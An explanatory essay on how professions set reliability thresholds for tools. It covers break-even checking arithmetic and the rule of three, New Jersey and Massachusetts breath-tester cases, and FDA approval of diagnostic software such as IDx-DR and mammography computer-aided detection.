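# How professions decide when a tool is reliable enough to rely on

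## What a reliability threshold is and how one is set

Doctors, engineers, forensic scientists and lawyers rely on instruments and programs they cannot take apart and inspect each time they use them. A police officer reads a number off a breath-alcohol tester, a radiologist looks at a mark that software has placed on a scan, and an aircraft maker trusts one program to translate another into instructions for a flight computer. Before these uses became routine, a profession, a regulator or a court had to decide that the tool was good enough. A reliance threshold is the standard they applied, meaning the error rate or other standard of evidence at which a profession permits its members to act on a tool's output.

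Professions that want to use an AI assistant now face the same decision. An AI assistant here means a general-purpose language model, together with its instructions and connected tools, that a professional uses for many kinds of task. Most older tools did one job, and the professions judged them on that job. They used a few ideas from statistics, engineering and law, and some short calculations about the consequences of errors.

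### Three meanings of "reliable"

In statistics and measurement, a reliable tool gives the same result when a measurement is repeated. The technical term is repeatability. JCGM's *measurement repeatability*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, defines it as precision under repeatability conditions, which roughly means using the same procedure, instrument and operator over a short time. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy every morning is highly repeatable but inaccurate.

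Engineers call a thing reliable if it is unlikely to fail over a given period. Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated interval and under stated conditions. The interval can be measured in hours, operating cycles or distance. Electropedia also defines reliability numerically, as the probability that an item performs as required between two points in time. A pump may be very reliable for a year in fresh water but likely to fail within a month in salt water, so a reliability figure is incomplete without an interval and a set of conditions.

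When lawyers call a conclusion reliable, they mean that it rests on a sound method. The US Supreme Court chose this sense of the word in its 1993 Daubert decision on expert testimony. In a footnote that appears in UMKC School of Law's *Daubert Footnotes*, the Court noted that scientists distinguish validity (whether a principle supports what it purports to show) from reliability (whether applying the principle produces consistent results). The Court said that by "evidentiary reliability" it meant trustworthiness, which in scientific matters would depend on validity. A court can therefore call a method unreliable even if the method gives the same answer every time.

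AI systems can also be repeatable without being accurate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 language models as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database. They ran each task five times and scored the consistency of the outcome as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded. A model that succeeds in half its runs scores 0. A model that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does a model that fails every time, because the score measures repeatability rather than accuracy.

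### Accuracy on average and in the case at hand

Measuring a tool's accuracy requires something to compare its output with. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adopts a definition of accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". Those accepted values are the reference standard against which a tool is scored. For a breathalyzer, the reference standard might be a gas with a known alcohol content. For software that reads scans, it might be a biopsy result or the majority view of three specialists, which is a weaker standard.

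Errors in the reference standard can make a test's results misleading. One of the two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used simulates customer service for an airline. Earlier researchers had found faults in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous specifications, so Rabanser and colleagues kept the other 26. The same models scored significantly higher for accuracy on those 26 tasks than on the full set, and their stated confidence matched their results much better. An agent that confidently solves a task but is graded against a wrong answer key appears both mistaken and overconfident.

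Professions use "verification" and "validation" for different stages of the work. Verification means checking that something meets its specification. Electropedia's *verification* describes it as a source of confidence that engineers built a system correctly to its stated requirements. Validation means checking that those requirements suit the job. JCGM's *validation* defines it as verification where the requirements are adequate for an intended use. Its example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum, since success with water does not show that the procedure works for serum. In everyday use, professionals also say "verification" when they mean checking a single output, as when a lawyer looks up a citation. Both uses occur in the cases that follow.

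Even a well-validated tool's accuracy is an average over many cases, but a professional must decide whether to rely on it for a particular patient or defendant. Suppose a program misreads 3 in 1,000 handwritten forms and no typed ones, and a tenth of the forms are handwritten. Its overall error rate is 3 in 10,000, but that figure is not much help to someone with a handwritten form, for whom the risk is ten times higher.

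A tool's own statement of confidence might close this gap, but only if it has both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches how often the tool is right. Of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Discrimination is whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A tool that is right nine times in ten and reports 90% confidence on every answer has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its user cannot tell which answer to check. Across models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on a broader set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

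### When checking pays

A reliability threshold is the error rate below which a professional may stop checking a tool's output. To set one, let p be the probability that an output contains an error that would go unnoticed without a check, H the cost of such an error, c the cost of a check, and d the share of errors that the check catches.

Acting on outputs without checking costs p × H on average. Checking costs c every time, plus the errors that slip through, which comes to c + p × (1 − d) × H. The difference between the two is what the check saves, p × d × H, less what it costs. Checking therefore pays when

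p × d × H > c,

and the break-even error rate is c ÷ (d × H). If a check costs 5, an error costs 10,000 and the check catches 80% of errors, the break-even rate is 5 ÷ 8,000 = 0.000625, or one error in 1,600 outputs. Above that rate, check everything. Below it, checking costs more than it saves.

Manufacturers have used a version of this for decades. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming compared the fraction of defective parts in a delivery with a break-even fraction, which is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. This is the formula above with a perfect check (d = 1). SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through two of his examples. A television maker tested every incoming circuit at $0.30 each, and a bad circuit cost $30 to repair later, so the break-even fraction was 0.01. Only 0.00015 of the circuits were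 bad, so the testing wasted about $0.296 per circuit, or $17.76 on each set of 60 circuits. At a department store, an inspection cost $0.25 and a mistake cost $500, so the break-even fraction was 0.0005. One transaction in 1,000 (0.001) was wrong, so checking every transaction was cheaper.

Medicine has its own form of threshold, with testing as an extra option. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities of disease from the risks and accuracy of a test and the benefits and risks of a treatment. A doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and order the test if it is in between. This model treats the test's accuracy as fixed. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many tests return a number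 on a scale, so the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was beforehand, and that ignoring this leads doctors to test too little.

The checking formula can also mislead, because it compares checking with not checking and does not determine whether to use the tool at all. If a careless checker catches only 20% of errors, the break-even error rate rises from 0.000625 to 0.0025, so checking looks less worthwhile, although the tool is no safer. With one error in 100 outputs and the original figures, unchecked use loses an average of 100 per output and checked use loses 25. Even with checking, the tool is therefore worth using only if it saves more than 25 per output compared with doing the work some other way.

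### How much testing a threshold demands

A threshold of 0.000625 is of little use unless someone can show that a tool meets it. If a tester runs 200 cases and sees no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. The tester can calculate an upper confidence bound, which is the highest error rate compatible with the results at a stated confidence level.

If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the error rate at which a tool would get through all n trials without an error only one time in twenty. For small p, that rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it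 whenever they read of an operation with no complications, and said it works for n above 30. For example, 31 operations without a complication are compatible with a complication rate of nearly one in ten.

Turned around, the rule gives the size of test that a threshold requires. Showing that p is below 0.000625 takes 3 ÷ 0.000625 = 4,800 trials without a single error. The answer moves a great deal with the stakes:

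| Check costs | Error costs | Share of errors caught | Break-even error rate | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 80% | 0.000625 | 4,800 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 80% | 0.00625 | 480 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 20% | 0.0025 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 80% | 0.00000625 | 480,000 |

Few tests of AI systems come near these numbers. The broader of the two benchmarks in Rabanser and colleagues' study has 165 tasks, so even a perfect score would leave an upper bound of about 1.8% on the failure rate, about 29 times the threshold in the first row. Nobody could test flight software for as long as its threshold requires.

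The calculation also depends on conditions that are easy to break. The trials must be independent. Running one question 4,800 times measures reliability only on that question, and running 4,800 questions built from the same template is not much better. The trials must also come from real use, with each kind of case appearing as often as it does in practice, which is why NIST wants testers to pair every accuracy figure with a test set representative of the expected conditions. The tool must stay the same after testing. Whoever scores the trials must also recognise every error, which again depends on the reference standard.

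Requiring 4,800 trials without an error can also reject good tools. A tool whose true error rate is half the threshold would pass only about 22% of the time. A tool that makes one error can still qualify, but the number of trials required rises to about 7,600.

Some statisticians think the rule is the wrong basis for a decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a 95% bound chosen out of caution can backfire when used in a calculation of costs, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and use everything known about the tool. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the overstatement of risk compounds when an analyst combines several such bounds. If every error rate seemed equally likely before the test, then after 4,800 clean trials the estimated chance of an error on the next one is 1 in 4,802, about a third of the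 upper bound. The estimate is better for comparing the costs of two tools, but a regulator deciding whether a manufacturer has proved its case has reason to prefer the bound, because it does not depend on how optimistic anyone was before the test.

### Who decides what an error costs

This arithmetic does not produce H. A test can measure an error rate, but deciding how bad a wrong diagnosis or a wrongful conviction is requires a value judgement. Even in manufacturing, where the losses are mostly money, *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but notes that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation.

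Philosophers of science have disagreed about whether scientists should make this judgement. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot avoid it. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should supply the probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same evidence that a vaccine is free of live virus might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children, and the scientist cannot tell from the hypothesis how the vaccine will be used.

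Jeffrey's division of labour works fairly well for tools. A laboratory can report no errors in 4,800 trials, and a hospital and a court can draw different conclusions from the report. His example also applies to AI assistants, since a tool with many uses has no single hypothesis H and so no single threshold. But Rudner's point still partly holds inside the laboratory, where somebody chose 95% confidence and decided what counted as an error. At 99% confidence, meeting the same threshold would take about 7,400 error-free trials.

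The professional usually bears the burden of checking, while much of the harm from an error falls on a patient or client. On the figures above, a professional who expects to bear only a tenth of the harm would stop checking once the error rate fell to 0.00625, which is ten times the right threshold for everyone taken together. This is one good reason for a profession or a regulator to set the threshold instead of leaving it to each user.

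### Four kinds of warrant

Professions have rarely had thousands of independent, realistic trials of a tool, and they have accepted other grounds for relying on one. The most direct is measured performance, where testers run the tool on cases with known answers and count the mistakes. The results apply only to the version and conditions tested.

A profession may also rely on a tool because its makers controlled how they built it, with written requirements, reviews and records of every change. Professions usually turn to this evidence when failures must be too rare to count. It is indirect, because a careful process can still produce a faulty product.

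Professions also rely on acceptance by experts. The US Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1993) quotes the best-known statement of the idea, a 1923 ruling that a technique must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Acceptance is easy to establish and draws on long experience, but its value depends on whether the experts could have found out if they were wrong.

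Finally, a professional can check each output. This requires the least knowledge of the tool. Rabanser and colleagues say AI coding assistants are widely used despite their imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. Each output adds more checking work, and the protection is limited by d, which professions have seldom measured.

In practice, one kind of warrant often depends on another. Deming's rule allows a factory to stop inspecting parts when measured performance is good enough, but only while the supplier's process stays under control. Papadakis, who applied the rule to several manufacturing cases, stresses that it assumes the process is monitored continuously and that no batches come from periods when it had gone wrong. In several of those cases, the process failed to become good enough over a long period, so the factories had to keep inspecting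 every part.

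## Breath-alcohol testers: calibration and its failures

An evidential breath tester is a machine in a police station whose printout can be used to convict a driver. In New Jersey, driving with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% or more is an offence even if the driver did not seem drunk, so a reading can prove guilt on its own. The most fully documented disputes over these machines concern Draeger's Alcotest.

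*State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), a New Jersey Supreme Court decision, gives the best account of how the Alcotest works. The machine measures the alcohol in a breath sample twice, once by how much infrared light the alcohol absorbs and once by the current it produces in a fuel cell. It then converts breath alcohol to blood alcohol by assuming a blood-to-breath ratio of 2,100 to 1. The true ratio varies between people, but the Court accepted this figure because it understates blood alcohol for the vast majority, although it overstates blood alcohol for a few.

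### From an approved model to a trusted unit

Samuel Chappell, who had worked at NIST for 38 years, told the Chun hearings that officials gain confidence in a legal measuring instrument by evaluating the model, verifying each new unit, and verifying it again at intervals. His testimony appears in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), along with a report by the special master, a retired judge the Court appointed to hear the evidence.

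The first step is type approval. Volpe, a laboratory of the US Department of Transportation, tested versions of the Alcotest on samples of known concentration, and a federal agency put the model on a list of conforming products. Edward Conde, who ran tests at Volpe, called such a listing "just a recommendation" to states choosing what to buy. The listing is evidence that the manufacturer can build an instrument that meets the specification, but a particular unit may have drifted or broken since it left the factory.

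Calibrating an individual breath tester means comparing its readings with a known standard and recording or correcting the difference. In New Jersey, a State Police coordinator does this with simulators, which are heated jars of water containing a known amount of alcohol. At a fixed temperature, a fixed proportion of the alcohol escapes into the air above the liquid, so the vapour can stand in for a breath of known strength. The coordinator heats the jars for an hour, uses a thermometer to check that each is within 0.2 degrees of 34 °C, and has the Alcotest adjust itself to the vapour from a 0.10% solution. They then use vapour from 0.04%, 0.08% and 0.16% solutions to check whether it reads correctly across the range.

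Andreas Stolz, the defence's expert in Cassidy, testified that an undetected error of one degree in the simulator's temperature would put later readings out by 7%. The Court gave the example of a driver at 0.075% whom the machine might read as 0.082%. A 7% error would actually give about 0.080%, which is still enough to convict. The danger to drivers comes from a simulator that is too cool, because its vapour is weaker than the label on the bottle implies, and a machine adjusted to read that vapour as 0.10% will read everyone too high.

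The thermometer therefore needs calibrating too, and so does the instrument used to calibrate it. A measurement is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, usually a national standard, with a stated uncertainty at every link. Measurement uncertainty is the range within which the true value plausibly lies, given everything that could have affected the measurement. If one link has no uncertainty figure, nobody can work out the uncertainty at the end of the chain. Traceability is a property of a measurement result, not of a device, and according to NIST's guidance, even calibration by NIST does not make an instrument's later results traceable.

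The chain also depends on the laboratories in it. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, means that an outside body has examined a laboratory and found it competent to make certain kinds of measurement. This is a stronger finding than accreditation under ISO 9001, a quality-management standard open to any company. In 2008, New Jersey's forensic office required its thermometers to be calibrated by a laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, but Draeger's service workshop, which certified the Alcotest's temperature probes, held only ISO 9001 accreditation. Accreditation is not essential for traceability, and it does not guarantee that any single measurement is correct, since a competent laboratory can still make errors.

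Other checks happen during the test. The officer watches the driver for 20 minutes so that alcohol left in the mouth can disperse. The machine measures a 0.10% control sample and stops unless the result is between 0.095% and 0.105%. The driver then gives two breaths at least two minutes apart, which produces four readings, and the machine requires a third breath if the readings differ too much. A second control test follows.

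### Uncertainty at the legal limit

Suppose a laboratory states that a tester's readings are uncertain by ±0.005 at roughly 95% confidence, and a driver's reading is 0.083%. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.078% to 0.088%, a range that includes the 0.080% limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.0025. If all true values near the reading also seemed equally likely before the test, there is about a 12% chance that the driver was under the limit.

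A court that compares the reading directly with the limit would convict. A court that first subtracts the stated uncertainty as a safety margin gets 0.078% and would not. Subtracting the margin has the same effect as requiring a reading of at least 0.085%:

| True concentration | Chance of reading 0.080% or more | Chance of reading 0.085% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 0.079% | 34% | 1% |
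| 0.083% | 88% | 21% |
| 0.090% | over 99.9% | 98% |

The margin almost eliminates wrongful convictions of drivers just below the limit, but it also clears about four in five drivers whose true level is 0.083%. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a value judgement.

The rules in Chun contain no such subtraction. The Alcotest reports the lowest acceptable reading and drops the third decimal place, and the New Jersey Supreme Court considered both practices favourable to the driver. Dropping the third decimal helps the driver only compared with rounding. A reading of 0.079% becomes 0.07% instead of 0.08%, but it was already under the limit, and 0.080% still counts as 0.08%. Taking the lowest of four readings provides a margin, but its size depends on how much the readings vary. It doesn't protect against a bad calibration, which shifts all four together.

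### New Jersey accepts the Alcotest, on conditions

Chun began with twenty people charged with drunk driving in Middlesex County who disputed their Alcotest results. They wanted to examine the source code, the human-readable instructions used to build the machine's software. Draeger refused, saying the code was proprietary. The special master held four months of hearings without it and found the machine generally reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and the Court sent the matter back so that each side could have a software firm examine the code.

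The review found an error in the program, which had space for only four readings but needed to store six when a driver gave three breaths. If the second fuel-cell reading was the lowest of the six, the machine left it out and reported the next lowest. Tests on known samples could easily miss this fault because it appeared only after a third breath. Draeger's own expert identified it, and the programmer responsible admitted it.

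Both sides' software experts also missed that the software compensated for ageing fuel cells, which the same programmer disclosed near the end of his testimony. If the control test showed signs of ageing, the program raised the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. Draeger had advertised the two measurements as completely independent, but agreement between them is weaker evidence if the software has moved one towards the other. The Court found the marketing wrong but the machine still reliable, partly because it had identified known samples correctly and partly because the fuel-cell reading was sometimes the higher of the two.

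The Court was stricter about how closely readings had to agree. The limit had been a difference of 0.01 percentage points between the highest and lowest readings, or 10% at higher concentrations. In 2003 a lower court wrongly described this limit as plus or minus 10%, which is twice as wide. Thomas Brettell, the state's chief forensic scientist, knew the description was mathematically wrong, but the state had Draeger reprogram the machine to use the wider limit. Requests for a third breath almost disappeared. The machine would have looked more consistent to anyone counting disagreements, although only the definition of agreement had changed.

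The Court restored the narrower range, which requires all four readings to lie within 0.005 of their mean, or within 5% of it if that is wider. Readings of 0.100, 0.101, 0.104 and 0.103 have a mean of 0.102 and pass. Readings of 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084 have a mean of 0.086, so the lowest acceptable value is 0.081. The 0.080 reading therefore fails the test, even though all four readings are at or above the legal limit. Results outside the range, including those the machine had already accepted, could no longer prove the offence.

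The Court approved the Alcotest on these terms in March 2008. It ordered corrections to the software and recalibration every six months instead of every year. Prosecutors had to give the defence twelve documents about the machine's upkeep, including its calibration records and certificates for the solutions, simulators, probes and thermometer. Some of the software changes were never made, and in 2013 the Court excused the state from several of them, including one that would have printed the thermometer's serial number on each calibration record. Coordinators wrote the number by hand instead.

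### The skipped thermometer check

Marc Dennis, a State Police sergeant, calibrated Alcotests in five New Jersey counties for more than seven years. In September 2016, prosecutors charged him with skipping the thermometer check on three machines in October 2015 and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure. The state identified 20,667 people who had given breath samples on machines he had calibrated. More than 13,000 of their cases had ended in a finding of guilt, according to an order of the New Jersey Supreme Court (2019).

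Eileen Cassidy had pleaded guilty based solely on her Alcotest result, eleven days before Dennis was charged. Her machine was not one of the three in the charges, but Dennis had calibrated it, and the state conceded that it could not confirm whether he had checked the temperature. She asked to withdraw her plea. The state asked the Supreme Court to decide, for all affected cases at once, whether skipping the check made the results unreliable.

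The state argued that the check was a useful extra, because two Draeger probes also measured the temperature, Draeger had tested them against traceable thermometers, and ten things would have to go wrong together for a bad calibration to escape notice. The special master found that three small faults would be enough, if the simulator was slightly off temperature and both probes were wrong by about the same amount. He thought this uncommon but plausible.

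Such faults may not be independent, because Draeger made and certified the simulators and both probes. One mistake in its workshop could affect all of them, and they would still agree. Brettell had added a separate thermometer to the procedure for this reason. He told the hearing that he had worried about "a bias or an error in Draeger's laboratory" spreading throughout the state's programme.

In November 2018, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that results from machines calibrated without the traceable thermometer were inadmissible. It ordered the state to notify everyone affected, relaxed the five-year deadline for challenging convictions, and vacated the conviction of Cassidy, who had died. Nobody had shown that her reading, or any other, was wrong. The state had the burden of proof but had never measured how much the missing check reduced reliability, although Brettell suggested that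 studies of the error rate might have been possible.

The court excluded even high readings because the state had not established that seven per cent was the largest error a missed fault could cause. An error of that size could not have brought a driver at 0.20% under the limit. The special master accepted that a large temperature error would eventually trigger an alarm, but the state could not show how large it had to be. With a proven maximum error, a court could have subtracted a defensible margin and perhaps kept the high readings.

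The Court had approved this model of machine after months of expert testimony, but that approval did not show whether Dennis had calibrated a particular unit properly. The evidence for each unit was largely his signature, and the Court recommended that coordinators also start recording the thermometer's readings. Reconstructing the calibration history took years. In the follow-up case, *State v. Zingis* (2024), the New Jersey Supreme Court received a 370-page report on which counties and defendants were affected, and the disputed evidence included a 180-page spreadsheet of calibrations and solution changes.

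Approval did not carry over to the next model either. When Draeger discontinued the machine, New Jersey moved to the Alcotest 9510, and in May 2023 the New Jersey Supreme Court appointed another judge to examine its reliability. The Court's *Notice and Order Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (2025) ended the stay on the affected prosecutions in December 2025.

### Withheld records in Massachusetts

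Massachusetts had already switched to the 9510 in 2011. The problem there was with the Office of Alcohol Testing, the state body that certified the machines. *SJC takes up lingering questions on ‘unreliable’ breath tests* describes evidence that the office defied court orders by intentionally withholding more than 50,000 calibration worksheets, some of which could have helped defendants.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, dealt with the consequences in *Commonwealth vs. Lindsey A. Hallinan* (2023). The ruling covered tests from June 2011 to April 2019, an estimated 27,000 cases according to WBUR (2023). Most of those tests had no calibration problem, but defendants deciding whether to plead guilty had lacked the records to identify the ones that did.

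The remedy in Massachusetts was narrower than New Jersey's. According to the Boston Bar Association's *Breath Test Litigation Update*, affected defendants are entitled to a presumption of egregious government misconduct, but must still show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty had they known of the misconduct. Each case therefore needs its own inquiry, sometimes long after the plea. Charles Crump, for example, pleaded guilty in 2013 after a reading of 0.14%. Murphy (2025), in *SJC*, reported an appeal ruling that the state was entitled to an evidentiary hearing before a judge let Crump withdraw his plea.

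The Office of Alcohol Testing renewed its accreditation as a calibration laboratory in 2022, but accreditation alone would not have given defence lawyers the missing worksheets. The Massachusetts State Police Crime Laboratory now posts each machine's certification documents, repair records and chain of custody on an online portal, where lawyers can look up the unit that tested their client.

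## Diagnostic software: approval by pre-set accuracy targets

Every copy of a program is the same, so diagnostic software largely avoids New Jersey's problem of a badly adjusted unit. Its accuracy still depends on the patients, the camera and the person taking the picture. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device, and a company usually has to satisfy the FDA before selling it. The evidence required ranges from a comparison with an older product to a clinical trial with accuracy targets fixed in advance.

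### Three routes to market

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three risk classes for devices. All device makers must follow general rules, such as registering the product and reporting adverse events. Most low-risk (class I) devices go on sale without a review. Most moderate-risk (class II) devices go through a review called 510(k), after the section of the law that created it.

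In a 510(k) submission, the maker argues that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. According to *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the two devices must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. The maker usually submits performance tests, often on stored data, and generally does not need a new clinical trial.

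A novel device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, so its maker asks for a De Novo classification. The maker has to show that the device is reasonably safe and effective, and the FDA can set requirements for that type of device, called special controls. Later products of the same type can use the first one as their predicate.

High-risk (class III) devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The maker must submit the protocols and results of clinical investigations, including any complications. The FDA refers the first device of each kind to an outside panel of advisers.

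Some medical software needs no review. Congress excluded certain programs that give recommendations to a health professional, provided that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations. For these programs, Congress relies on the professional to check each output.

*The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96%) were authorised through the 510(k) pathway, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) reports the same 96% share for 510(k) among 1,430 entries up to the end of 2025. Each entry is an authorisation, so a product can appear again when its maker updates it. About three quarters of the entries are for radiology. None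 uses generative AI, and the FDA (2026) is still collecting comments on that technology.

### IDx-DR, a detector of diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which blinds more than 24,000 Americans each year. Doctors can treat it well if they find it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR analyses photographs taken at a primary care clinic and reports whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist, without a doctor having to look at the images. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo pathway in April 2018, the first time the agency had authorised an autonomous diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine.

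IDx-DR is intended only for adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only for use with one model of camera, according to the FDA decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. The software checks for "more than mild" retinopathy, which includes swelling at the centre of the retina. The label warns that it does not screen for glaucoma. In the main trial, the software flagged only five of the 11 people who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

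Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices. The maker of the system, IDx-DR, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it and to the results until the trial ended. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training.

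The reference standard used better images than the software received. Professional photographers took three-dimensional images that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images did, and they also scanned its thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results.

The researchers reported sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. For 819 people they had both a grade from the experts and an answer from the software. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. Partway through, the researchers had begun to seek out people with poorly controlled blood sugar, to find enough cases. The main analysis, which adjusted specificity for this, gave the following results:

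| | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval | Value the trial had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% |

Both results beat their targets, but the last column shows that the formal test was easier. Abràmoff and colleagues defined success as showing that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, which the trial did comfortably. It also showed that specificity was above its 82.5% target, but not that sensitivity was above its 85% target, because the confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%. With the same share of cases detected, the trial would have needed about 750 people with the disease to show that the software met the sensitivity target.

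The software, whose results nobody checks, missed one in eight cases, mostly in people with less advanced disease. It caught all 16 people with the most advanced form and 37 of the 38 whose disease threatened their sight, as judged from the photographs. The FDA reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a patient whom the software misses has another chance at the next screening. A false alarm leads to an eye examination that the patient should be having every year anyway. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly had detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. A sensitivity of 85% is a reasonable target under these conditions, but it would be too low for a disease that kills within weeks.

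The result also depends on what clinics do when the software gives no answer. It rejected the photographs of 33 people because the image quality was too poor, and ten of those people had the disease. If those ten count as missed, sensitivity falls to 83%. According to the label, clinics should retest or refer such patients at once. If every clinic does so, the ten count as caught and sensitivity is 88%.

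### The chance that a positive result is right

A patient whom IDx-DR has flagged wants to know how likely it is that the software is right. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the disease is among the people tested:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × disease rate) ÷ [sensitivity × disease rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − disease rate)]

In the trial, 173 of 238 positive results (73%) were correct. The search for high-risk patients raised that figure, because 32% of them had the disease, compared with 19% of the other 500 participants. The table below applies the trial's adjusted sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 people at each of two clinics, one where 20% have the disease and one where 5% do.

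| Per 1,000 people tested | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positive results | 174 | 44 |
| False alarms | 74 | 88 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 70% | 33% |
| Missed cases | 26 | 6 |
| Chance that a negative result is right | 97% | 99% |

At the second clinic, two out of three alarms are false, although the software is as accurate as at the first. Successful screening can raise a clinic's share of false alarms, because IDx-DR is for people without a previous diagnosis and each round removes the cases it finds from the group tested next.

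The FDA's special controls for this type of software require makers to test it under realistic conditions and report its sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals. They set no minimum for any of these figures. The 85% and 82.5% targets applied to one trial, and later products do not automatically have to meet them.

### Twenty years of marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist then decides which ones need attention. The FDA approved it in 1998 through premarket approval, the agency's most demanding route. Radiologists hardly used it at first. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay more for mammograms read with the software, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms.

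Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, looked at 625,625 mammograms that 271 American radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009, and used cancer registries to find out which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. With the software they found slightly more cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, but no more invasive ones.

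Radiologists had chosen when to use the software and may have used it on harder cases. Lehman and colleagues therefore also compared how 107 radiologists performed with and without it. The radiologists' sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without, though the researchers advised caution about this subgroup analysis. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the main results. The researchers also cite an earlier review of ten studies, which found that the software led radiologists to recall more women for further tests without finding significantly more cancers. By 2015 the software was costing more than $400 million a year. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* reported on a commentary that called on Medicare to stop paying for it.

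The early studies showed that the software could mark cancers on selected mammograms. In a real clinic, only about five women in 1,000 have a cancer to find, and the radiologist sees most of those cancers unaided. In the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues considered, the software would help radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. It would also make between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks, and the radiologist would have to dismiss them all while acting on the mark for the extra cancer. Testing the software alone cannot show whether radiologists can do that. Radiologists may also relax when the software marks nothing. In one large study, they were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had not marked it.

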